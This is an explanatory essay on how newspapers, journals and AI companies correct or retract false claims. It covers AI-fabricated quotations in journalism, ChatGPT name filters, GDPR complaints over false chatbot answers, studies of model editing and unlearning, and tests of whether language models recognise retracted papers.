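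This correction procedure relies on print's fixed wording and on two other conditions that printed newspapers met automatically. The erroneous sentence has a known location, such as page 5, where people can look for a correction. Many of Wednesday's readers also buy the newspaper on Thursday, so a notice reaches a good share of the people the error misled.

News websites meet the last condition less well, because someone who arrives from a search engine may never return. The sites can also change a page without telling readers. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016* quotes the journalist Craig Silverman, who described this "scrubbing" as effectively a cover-up. Few news outlets keep a central page of corrections, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many errors an outlet fixes.

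### How well corrections work

Newspapers correct very few of their errors. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, collected 3,600 local stories from ten American newspapers and asked a main source of each story to check it for factual errors. According to Slate, about 69% replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those 1,220 stories, or less than 2%.

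Maier assumed that the sources were right, though some probably were not, and most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title. But of the 130 sources who said they had asked for a correction, only four got one. *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (Maier, 2009) contrasts this with surveys in which most American editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. Maier's data are about two decades old, and complaining has become easier since. Even so, the gap between what journalists believed and what their newspapers did is a reason to count corrections rather than rely on a publisher's policy.

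A low number of corrections is not a sign of accuracy, however. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributed the increase to the email address and free telephone line the newspaper had set up for reporting errors. An AI company that published its corrections would similarly look worse than a competitor that published none.

Published corrections often leave out useful information. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes a study by Bugeja and Peterson of Iowa State University in which only 30% of corrections gave the date of the error and very few explained how it had happened.

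People who see a correction tend to believe it. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then randomly assigned them to five groups. One saw no correction, one saw CBC retract the story, one saw a critic question it, and two saw both messages in different orders. The table compares the first three groups.

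| What participants saw next | Still thought the claim somewhat or very accurate | Change in trust in CBC, on a four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.3% | (comparison group) |
| A critic's doubts | 53.2% | −0.06 |
| CBC's own retraction | 19.0% | −0.11 |

CBC's retraction changed far more minds than the critic did, but it slightly reduced trust in the outlet. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only asked why anyone had trusted the source. The experiment also used a single story, from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured beliefs immediately. But it shows why an outlet might prefer to keep quiet about an error nobody else has noticed, since it loses no trust by doing so.

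Newer studies disagree about whether corrections harm a source's credibility. De Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (2026), in *Explain Yourself*, tested 178 people on science and technology news and found that a correction made the author seem less expert. Explaining to readers why corrections are valuable raised trust in the author and the article. In two experiments reported in *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it*, people who heard a news source correct itself relied less on the false claim and trusted the source as much as before. These results suggest that an outlet that corrects itself loses a little trust at worst, and that its readers end up better informed.

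### Two journalists and their invented quotations

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published a quotation falsely attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, saying that "turncoats" who had switched parties should resign that night and stand for election again. In the real speech, which the newspaper later quoted, Poilievre used milder language and instead proposed letting constituents petition to remove such politicians.

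A reader flagged the quotation on the social network Bluesky the next day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation had by then also appeared in print, on page A7.

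The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is better than the footnote that IPSO rejected in the hair-straightener case because it explains what was wrong with the original. It says that "A.I. rendered" the summary as a quotation and holds the reporter responsible for not checking it, but it does not explain what her editors did to verify the quotation or why the correction took more than two weeks. Afterwards the newspaper sent its freelancers a reminder of its rules on AI, although the reporter was its Canada bureau chief, not a freelancer. Pugliese observed in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* that the newspaper had given the public no further account of the error.

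Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, had months to correct false quotations in his newsletter and did not. He began writing the newsletter, which was about journalism, in October 2025 as a fellow of Mediahuis, NRC's owner. An NRC reporter found that 15 of his 53 pieces contained false quotations, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026). Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had never said the words, Euronews (2026) reported. Vandermeersch had summarised reports with AI tools and then quoted from the summaries.

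Tobitt reports that he had realised late in 2025 that two of the pieces contained AI-generated quotations. In his public statement, *I am admitting my mistake*, he wrote that he should have corrected the errors as soon as he knew of them and that "NRC did so in my place". His fellowship is now suspended. He understood the risk, having often told colleagues that humans must oversee AI. But apparently nobody with the power to insist on a correction was checking his newsletter, and he could expect an admission to embarrass him.

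The delay mattered because other writers copy quotations. The Columbia Journalism Review, whose own writer has been misquoted, describes invented quotations and citations spreading through journalism and academic work. Still, Vandermeersch's newsletters stayed at known addresses with their wording unchanged, so NRC could compare each quotation with its supposed source and count the false ones. The Danish newspaper Berlingske could be similarly precise when it found AI fabrications in an article in May 2026. It removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations elsewhere.

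### What an AI company can change

A chatbot has no stored article to amend. It generates each answer from its weights, the user's question and any documents it retrieves, and it may word the next answer differently. To correct a false statement, the company has to change something that makes the statement likely. Suppose a chatbot tells people that the builder from the Swedish example was convicted of fraud. The company has roughly four options.

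An AI company can put a filter between the model and the user. OpenAI did this for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. TechSpot explains that ChatGPT had claimed he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI added a filter that stopped ChatGPT from producing his name. By late 2024 people had discovered that ChatGPT could not produce several other names either, including that of Jonathan Turley, whom it had linked to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. Benj Edwards, then at Ars Technica, traced the practice to the settlement with Hood in April 2023. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed this as speculation, and Edwards defended his reporting in the comments.

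A filter takes effect immediately, and it stops the false statement however the user words the question. It also stops true statements, so ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood had exposed the bribery. According to the Ars Technica report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, mentioning a blocked name ended the conversation. This affected everyone who shared the name, and one blocked name, David Mayer, is fairly common. The filter had not changed the model. Willison (2024) pointed out that the block covered only OpenAI's consumer apps, so other companies' products could still get the name, and perhaps the falsehood, through OpenAI's programming interface. A narrower filter might block only sentences that connect the builder with fraud, but it would miss some wordings.

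The second option is to change the sources. Many chatbots search the web or a database before they answer. The company could remove a page that contains the false claim, or add a note with the correct facts for the system to retrieve whenever someone asks about the builder. The note is easy to read, date and withdraw, which makes this the closest of the four options to a newspaper correction. But the note has no effect when the chatbot answers without searching, and the model may rely on a different document. Retrieval also makes answers slower.

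The company can also train a new model on better data or train the existing one further on correct answers. The builder may have to wait months for a new model, and there may be nothing to remove from the data, because a chatbot can invent a conviction that no document mentions. Further training can change the existing model's answers to unrelated questions.

Finally, the company can try to edit the stored fact directly. Researchers usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is in" and "Paris". A typical method locates the parts of the network that seem to connect the subject with the object, then adjusts the weights there until the model gives a new object. Fabrications are harder to correct this way. The model may have no stored fact about the builder, and may produce "fraud" only because it is a plausible way to complete a sentence about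 a court case. The correct answer is also that he has no conviction, which is harder to insert as a new object than the name of a different city.

### What happens when researchers edit a model

Researchers judge an edit by four tests. In the builder's case, the model should give the corrected answer to the original question (reliability) and when the question is reworded (generalisation). Its answers about other people should stay the same (locality). Its answers should also reflect what follows from the correction, for instance that a rule against hiring people with fraud convictions does not apply to the builder (portability).

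Early studies of model editing reported success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests had been too easy. They gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, so an early mistake couldn't lead to more. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so a model could pass even if it would have gone on to contradict itself. When models answered normally, six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of the questions that one model had previously got wrong. The best method fixed 61% and the worst about 1%. Those figures are for one edit at a time, and average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

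Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the damage. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of directions. The points vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues measure how much an edit disturbs direction *k* by

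R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

where *c_k* is how far the edit moves a point in that direction, *n* is the number of sample texts, and σ_k/√n is how far points normally vary in it. If *R_k* is above 1, the edit has moved the point further than its usual variation. In one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, the largest σ was about 128 million times the smallest. A shift that is trivial in the strongest direction could therefore swamp the weakest. In the simplest case these disturbances add up in proportion to the number of edits.

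Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. Larger disturbances went with less reliable edits for two older methods, ROME and MEMIT, but showed no clear relationship with reliability for a newer one, AlphaEdit. Their practical comparison gave a clearer result. After a series of edits with AlphaEdit, a reasoning model gave the corrected answer 46% of the time, the best result of any method that changed weights. With a simple system that stored the corrections as text and retrieved them, the figure was 90%. Even with retrieval, the model often failed to draw the right conclusions from a correction it could read, scoring only 45% on portability, but with AlphaEdit it scored under 8%.

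Editing can also make a model worse at using retrieved corrections. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then asked it about unedited facts. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The table compares its accuracy with its score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

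| Editing method | MMLU score | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Cautious fine-tuning (LoRA) | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

The fine-tuned model matched the original's exam score exactly but was worse at deciding which document to believe. Anand made the test unusually hard by including all three documents every time, so an ordinary search would probably do less harm. The AlphaEdit result is more alarming because the model still gave the edited facts correctly every time but did barely better than guessing on the exam. A company that checked only whether its corrections had worked would have missed the damage. Ren and colleagues had found that AlphaEdit preserved another model's reasoning after 100 edits, so the damage seems to depend on the model and the number of edits.

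Training a model on short stories that give new facts some context looks more promising. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a model trained this way remained stable over five batches of edits and lost nothing on MMLU. But Anand's fine-tuned model also lost nothing on MMLU, so somebody would need to repeat his test with conflicting documents before relying on this method.

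All of these experiments used fairly small models whose weights are public, and AI companies may have better, unpublished methods. On the published evidence, though, a company correcting a claim about one person should give the chatbot a reliable source to retrieve, perhaps with a temporary filter while it tests the result. Editing the weights for each complaint would be a mistake, since a popular chatbot could easily need more than 1,000 corrections.

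### Telling people who received the false answer

None of these changes reaches anyone who has already read that the builder is a fraudster. A customer who asked about him in March and hired someone else would never learn that the company fixed the answer in April.

The company could often send her the correction. If she has an account and a saved conversation, software could search past answers for the builder's name near words such as "fraud" and "convicted", then place a correction in each conversation it found. A newspaper usually can't do this because it doesn't know who read a particular article. The search would miss some wordings, and it could not reach people who had deleted their conversations or used the chatbot without an account. It would also scan private conversations, which many users would dislike, although the company could limit it to claims that someone had proved false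 and that were likely to cause serious harm.

An experiment suggests that users would accept a correction from the chatbot that misled them. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. Participants corrected by Drew rated it 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups.

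In Sen and Lee's experiment, the chatbot lost less trust when it corrected itself than when others corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage its credibility, but the experiment cannot quite show this because it had no group in which the error went uncorrected. The conversation also took only about 15 minutes, so participants still remembered the claim. A correction sent months later might confuse people who had forgotten the chatbot's original answer, so it would need to repeat that answer.

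### Complaints under EU data protection law

People in the EU already have a legal right to have false data about them corrected. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, has cited the article in two complaints against OpenAI.

The first complaint, in April 2024, was about a date of birth that ChatGPT kept getting wrong, which Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) was his own. OpenAI replied that it was technically impossible to correct the date and offered to filter or block the information on certain prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The GDPR's drafters could expect a company to hold a date of birth in a database, where a clerk can find and change it. OpenAI had no such entry to change, but it seems unreasonable for a company to escape a duty to correct data because it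 chose a technology that makes correction difficult.

The second complaint was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the answer also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, which would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him. noyb (2025) sent the complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, accusing OpenAI of breaking the accuracy rule.

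By then OpenAI had updated its model to correct the claim, but noyb also wanted the company to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. One of the group's lawyers did not accept that a "tiny disclaimer" about possible mistakes was enough. The lawyer was right that a general warning is no substitute for a correction. The warning applies equally to every answer, so Holmen's neighbours could not have learned from it that this one was false.

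Neither complaint has led to a reported decision. Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the Schrems case, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took up. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending 19 months after filing. The DPC also took the lead in the Holmen case, which noyb listed as pending after 20 months.

Italy's regulator acted faster and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. PPC Land explains that the court did so on jurisdictional grounds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, so the Italian authority should have handed over its unfinished case. The judgment therefore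 offers little guidance on what a company must do about a false answer.

Some people have obtained a partial remedy by agreement. DPC (2026) describes a complaint against an AI company that ended when the company gave the complainant the personal data they had requested and undertook to filter their verified data out of future training. The DPC treated the matter as settled because the complainant did not object in time. A promise to filter data may help with later models, but it would have done little for Holmen, whose problem was a crime that ChatGPT had made up.

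### A false alert in the BBC's name

Holmen knew that OpenAI controlled the text, but the BBC had a more complicated problem when Apple used AI to summarise news alerts on its customers' phones. One summary falsely attributed to the BBC a report that Luigi Mangione, an American murder suspect, had killed himself. The law firm Bird & Bird lists other false alerts from the service, including one that named Luke Littler as world darts champion before he had played. Apple suspended the service.

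Readers would naturally complain to the BBC, because its name was on the alert. But the BBC's report needed no correction, and the BBC could not change or withdraw Apple's summary. It could publish a denial, but many people who had seen the alert would probably miss it. Apple controlled the summary but faced less damage to its reputation as a source of news. In the complaint against mirror.co.uk, by contrast, the newspaper controlled what appeared under its name, so IPSO could order it to act.

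Suspending the service was the right decision and prevented more false alerts, but it left the old ones uncorrected. Apple could have sent every phone that had subscribed to BBC alerts a second alert saying that the first was wrong and that the BBC was not to blame. A company that rewrites other people's news should have to offer the original publisher this kind of correction, because the publisher cannot issue it.

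### What a correction record would contain

A proper correction record for a chatbot would need more detail than a newspaper's footnote, because readers cannot look up the original answer. Each entry should give:

- the false statement, the questions that led to it, and the product, model version and dates involved;
- when someone reported it, who at the company decided that it was false, and on what evidence;
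- whether the company used a filter, a new source, further training or an edit to the weights;
- how often the statement appeared before and after the change, in many wordings and in every product that uses the model;
- any harm the change did to other answers;
- how many users received the statement, as far as the company can tell, and how many it informed;
- a named person or office to contact if the statement comes back.

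The frequency matters because a chatbot's answers vary. If the company asked about the builder 200 times and the conviction came up 46 times before the change and twice afterwards, the change would have greatly reduced the problem without solving it. Unlike a newspaper, which can say that it has corrected a sentence, an AI company can often say only that the sentence has become rare. It should repeat the test whenever it releases a new model.

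A public entry that named the builder would also spread the accusation. The company could publish the entry without his name and let him and the regulator see the full version. This is harder for a newspaper, because its readers can usually find the article.

No major AI company appears to publish a record like this. OpenAI may keep something similar internally, but according to noyb's first complaint, it did not tell Schrems what data had led to his false date of birth or where they came from. Outsiders have started to keep partial records. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* lists the names that ChatGPT refused to produce and links them to earlier reports about Hood and Turley. The OECD runs a similar monitor, whose entry *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) covers the Holmen case in a summary labelled "AI generated". These projects can record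 that a chatbot made a false claim, but they depend on the company to reveal how it fixed the problem and whom it told.

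## Retraction and removal

A correction fixes one claim and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. If the whole work is unreliable, a scientific journal can retract it, publicly telling readers to stop relying on it while keeping it available. News sites more often delete a suspect article. AI companies have no good way to retract or delete a single thing that a model has learned, and the closest they come is withdrawing the model.

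### How a journal retracts a paper

COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) reserve retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings, whether the flaws come from misconduct or honest mistakes. Retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. Editors can also use two milder notices, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives the criteria for all three.

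| Notice | When a journal should use it |
|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions intact and does not involve misconduct |
| Expression of concern | There are credible and significant doubts, but the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is still running |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence of unreliable findings, misrepresentation or misconduct, or nobody can verify who wrote the paper |

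A journal should also retract a review article if its conclusions depend on papers that journals have since corrected or retracted.

Anyone can raise a concern, but the editor makes the final decision because the editor is responsible for the journal's content. The publisher can help investigate, make recommendations and co-sign the notice, but should overrule the editor only if the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, from the retraction news site Retraction Watch, adds that editors need not wait for authors to cooperate or for a university to finish its own inquiry.

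A retraction notice must be factual, free to read and linked to the article, as the publisher MDPI explains in *Amending the Scientific Record*. The previous version of COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) also asked journals to state who was retracting the article and why. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some notices still reveal only that the journal has retracted the paper. Readers cannot tell from such a notice whether to distrust the data, the analysis or the authors' other work.

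A retracted paper normally stays online. Under *Corrections and Retraction*, the policy of JARCS, a journal at the University of Tehran, the article gets a "Retracted" watermark, and the article and the retraction notice link to each other. Because the paper is still available, scientists who built on it can work out which of their results depended on the faulty part, and anyone can judge whether the journal was right to retract it.

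### Totals and delays

The best-known public database of retractions held over 63,000 in February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), and over 68,000 by mid-November, according to Retraction Watch. The increase may include older retractions that the site's staff had only just recorded. Retraction is still rare. A 2023 analysis by Nature found that journals had retracted just over 0.2% of the papers published in 2022.

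Many retractions come in batches. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted 119 papers in October over concerns including suspected paper mills, businesses that sell research papers to people who need publications. COPE wants each notice in a batch to explain that the paper belongs to a group affected by the same manipulation. Because some authors may have had no part in it, it also recommends offering them a new review before the notices appear.

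Publishers also differ in how readily they retract. According to Retraction Watch, the researcher Oppenlaender analyzed database records from 1997 to early 2026 and found that Elsevier retracted the least of the publishers studied. Oppenlaender attributed such differences partly to editorial cultures and methods of detection, so a low retraction rate is weak evidence that a publisher's papers are sound.

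A retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Nature article. Nobody knows how much of that time passes after someone complains, because journals seldom disclose when they learned of a problem. COPE sets no deadline, since cases vary so much. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland who has exposed many faulty papers, considers this too vague and wants journals to publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract.

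In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies proposed that editors finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. Its report, *Corrections and Retractions*, also recommends that journals publish interim notices and release machine-readable retraction data. Editors would judge whether a paper is reliable without waiting for its authors' institution to decide whether anyone was culpable. This should make retraction faster, which matters because readers need to know that a measurement is wrong long before an inquiry has established intent.

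National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that the Academies postponed the release of the committee's report by five days because some references gave authors the wrong first names. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody had checked the final list. An Israeli account, בליזובסקי's *האקדמיות בארה"ב* (2026), reports that the journal *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The Academies replied that the cited works were real and that a detection tool had not flagged any AI-generated text. Whatever produced the wrong names, the check came too early, as did the editor's approval of the council summary that an AI tool later shortened.

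### Deleted news articles

In 2025, Business Insider removed 38 personal essays because of doubts about who had written them. Tobitt lists several more removals in 2026. The Australian news site Crikey took down four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasings. Crikey prohibits such use, but its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that nobody had sent Tarnawsky the rules.

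The Sydney Morning Herald removed an opinion piece by Cath Ellis, a professor who researches academic integrity. Her university said she had given Microsoft's Copilot 40,000 words of her own material to work from. Ellis maintained that she wrote the piece "with" AI and that AI did not write it. Marie Claire Australia removed an article containing a stray passage from an AI tool, even though its publisher said the reporter had broken no rules.

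Deletion makes these disputes hard to settle. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, had accused Crikey of publishing a largely AI-written article, which is more than Tarnawsky admitted. Readers can no longer check either account against the article. People who remember a false claim from a deleted article may find only a missing page, and someone the article wronged may have trouble proving what it said. A web archive may happen to hold a copy.

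The case for removal is stronger when the author does not exist. Nobody can vouch for anything in such a piece, and a personal essay about invented experiences keeps deceiving readers as long as it stays up. The Mississippi Free Press compromised on its column by a fictitious writer, keeping the page but replacing the text with a notice. Readers could learn that the newspaper had published the column and regretted it, but they could no longer read it.

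The New York Times preserved more of the record when it discovered that a freelancer's book review contained material from a Guardian review. The freelancer said an AI tool had inserted it. The newspaper stopped working with him and explained the problem in a note at the top of the review, much as a journal would. A news site that worries about readers skipping the note could make them click through it to reach the text. Complete removal then makes sense mainly when the text itself is harmful, for example because it exposes someone's private life.

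### Retractions because of AI

Journals have retracted papers over several kinds of AI error. The most famous is a drawing of a rat with impossibly large genitals and nonsensical labels, in a paper that a Frontiers journal published in February 2024 and retracted within days. The authors had credited the image to Midjourney, an AI image generator, but this did not prevent the retraction, because the figures were wrong. According to the publisher, a reviewer had objected to the figures, but the authors did not respond and the journal's editors published the paper anyway.

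Invented references have also led to retractions. In September 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the editors of a higher education journal had written an editorial with fake references. By 19 November the publisher, Taylor & Francis, had retracted what appears to be the same editorial, Retraction Watch reported. That took about ten weeks, within the National Academies' proposed limit. The publisher had good reason to act, because the editors could hardly judge their own work impartially.

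Retracting the editorial was an easy choice because it contained no experiment that might still be valid without its references. The choice is harder for a research paper with sound data and two invented citations in its introduction. Journals may face it often, since one analysis found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in the medical database PubMed in 2026, according to Retraction Watch. If the findings do not depend on the invented references, a correction would usually be enough, provided that someone checks whether the authors were equally careless with their data.

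In 2023 Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist, found the phrase "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in a paper in Physica Scripta. In September, Nature reported that the authors had confirmed using ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript. The journal's publisher decided to retract the paper because the authors had not declared this.

### When hidden AI use is the only fault

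The Physica Scripta decision raises the question of whether a journal should retract a paper whose findings may be sound. The 2025 COPE guidelines allow it, since they list undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation, alongside fraud and fictitious authorship.

People who favour retraction can argue that journals depend on authors' honesty, and that an author who hid one thing may have hidden others. A reader who does not know that an AI system produced some of the sentences or analyses also cannot tell which of them the authors checked. If a journal only added the missing disclosure, authors would have little reason to be honest at the start, because the only consequence of getting caught would be an extra line in the acknowledgements.

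That last argument treats retraction as a punishment, which COPE says it is not. Readers also take a retraction to mean that the findings are unreliable. If the findings hold, a retraction misleads them, and people who prepare medical reviews may discard good evidence. Enforcement would also be arbitrary. Since so few authors disclose AI use, journals would mostly catch those who forgot to delete a chatbot's button label, including researchers who had used the chatbot to improve their English, and would miss more careful authors.

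Neither of the milder notices quite suits undisclosed AI use. In Science Editor's summary, a correction is for errors not associated with misconduct, and a journal might regard concealment as misconduct. An expression of concern is for unresolved doubts, but the authors may already have admitted using AI. Even so, a correction that discloses the AI use seems right if AI only helped with the wording and the authors can produce their data and explain their reasoning. If AI contributed to the evidence and the authors cannot say how, the journal should retract the paper. It could cite COPE's separate ground of serious concerns about accountability, which describes the fault better than the missing disclosure does.

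### Retracted papers that people still use

Retraction does not stop people from citing a paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Some citing authors had probably saved a copy before the retraction, or taken the reference from another article without opening the original.

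Retraction Watch reports that just over 400 US patents also cite retracted papers. A citation can lead an engineer to the faulty result, though it does not show that the invention depends on that result. If a language model's training data includes these articles and patents, it will contain the claim many times without the retraction.

### Whether language models notice

In 2025 Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, and colleagues published *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. It answered yes, or leaned towards it, about two-thirds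 of the time.

That study left open whether the model lacked information about the retractions or failed to mention them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles and asked directly about their retraction status. Journals had retracted the articles before October 2023, early enough for news of the retractions to appear in the models' training data. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the articles as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12%).

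All three models recognised the same 14 articles as retracted, whereas chance would have produced agreement on fewer than one. They had evidently learned about some retractions, but for 125 articles none of them recognised the retraction. The prompt may have increased the misses by telling the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many replies said only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Newer or larger models might do better. But these were famous cases, and models are likely to recognise even fewer retractions of obscure papers.

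Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. When the models were given the full text, they wrongly identified an article as retracted 55 times, or in about 0.1% of usable answers, although nearly half of their answers were missing or in the wrong format. For one sound mathematics article, a model made up a full retraction notice that accused the article's authors of plagiarism and cited COPE's guidelines. Such errors are rare, but one could damage a researcher's reputation far more than a missed retraction would.

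The models also could not identify on their own which papers deserved retraction. When Thelwall prompted them to look for clear errors in research methods, Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles. Spot checks found that some of these errors did not exist and others were trivial.

Tools that search the literature should do better, since they can look up a paper's status. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported a test of four of them that used questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. None of the tools mentioned the retractions.

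| Research tool | Retracted papers it cited, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 |
| Perplexity | 11 |
| Elicit | 5 |

Consensus then added better retraction data. When the magazine repeated the test that August, the tool cited five of the 21 papers. A sample this small, from one field, cannot rank the tools reliably, but the improvement suggests that much of the problem was missing data, which could be fixed without a better language model.

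### One retracted paper inside an AI system

In March 2023 Nature published a paper reporting a material that conducted electricity without resistance near room temperature, which could have transformed power grids. Nature retracted the paper that November. A company that gathered training text that summer would have collected the paper, excited news stories and some sceptical comments, but no retraction notice, so software could not have flagged the paper. Because the typical delay before retraction is 2.4 years, many retracted papers will have entered the training data of at least one generation of models in the same way.

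A company that gathered text in 2024 could have checked its documents against a retraction database. Each paper has a permanent identifier, so software could find Nature's copy and either exclude it or clearly mark it as retracted. The news stories would be harder to handle, because they repeat the claim and often lack the identifier. Once training begins, all these texts affect the same weights, and no label remains attached to the claim.

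Thelwall quotes Gemma's account of a retracted superconductivity paper alongside the official retraction notice. That account attributed the journal's retraction to problems with reproducibility and data fabrication. The notice cited misdescribed materials, measurements and data processing, and doubts about the electrical resistance data, but contained no accusation of fabrication. A university investigation later concluded that the lead scientist had committed misconduct, so Gemma may have merged the notice with that finding. The National Academies want editors and institutions to keep these judgements separate, but a model can combine them when it describes a retraction.

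A flag works better at the moment of retrieval. If a user asks whether room-temperature superconductors exist, a chatbot with a search tool can check the retraction status of every paper it finds before it answers. This check uses the current database, however old the model's training data are. The models in Thelwall's study were good at using a flag when it was in the text they were given. His comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with the word "RETRACTED" in their titles, and the models identified them in eight of nine attempts, compared with the 12–18% for unmarked articles. Nine attempts are very few, but the difference is large.

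The search tool should check a paper's identifier and title against retraction records rather than rely on a warning in the text, because the copy it finds or a user uploads may be an old one without a warning. The chatbot then has to include the warning in its answer. A user who had read about the discovery elsewhere would be puzzled if the chatbot silently dropped the paper. Explaining the retraction and linking to the notice would answer the question she probably has.

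A retraction database cannot help with most news articles. If a publisher deletes an article after a crawler has collected it, the crawler may later find only an error page, which does not show why the article is gone. This is another reason for news sites to leave a notice at the original address, which software as well as readers could act on.

### Machine unlearning

Researchers have also tried to make models forget. Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The dependable method is to delete the data and train a new model, but for a large model this is far too slow and expensive to do after every retraction. Faster methods adjust the existing weights. One common approach looks for weights *w* that minimise

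L(w) = L_keep(w) − λ · L_forget(w)

where each L measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. The first set contains material that the model should keep, and the second contains material that it should forget. Because of the minus sign, the model improves its score by getting worse at predicting the second set. The number λ controls how hard the method pushes. If it is too small, the model remembers, and if it is too large, the model can lose unrelated abilities.

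To test unlearning, researchers need to know how the model would behave if it had never been trained on the data. *TOFU* (Maini et al., 2024) makes this possible by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, applied unlearning methods to some of the invented authors, and compared the result with a model that had never encountered them. A successful method should make the two models behave alike while leaving knowledge of the other invented authors intact. None of the methods they tested did this well.

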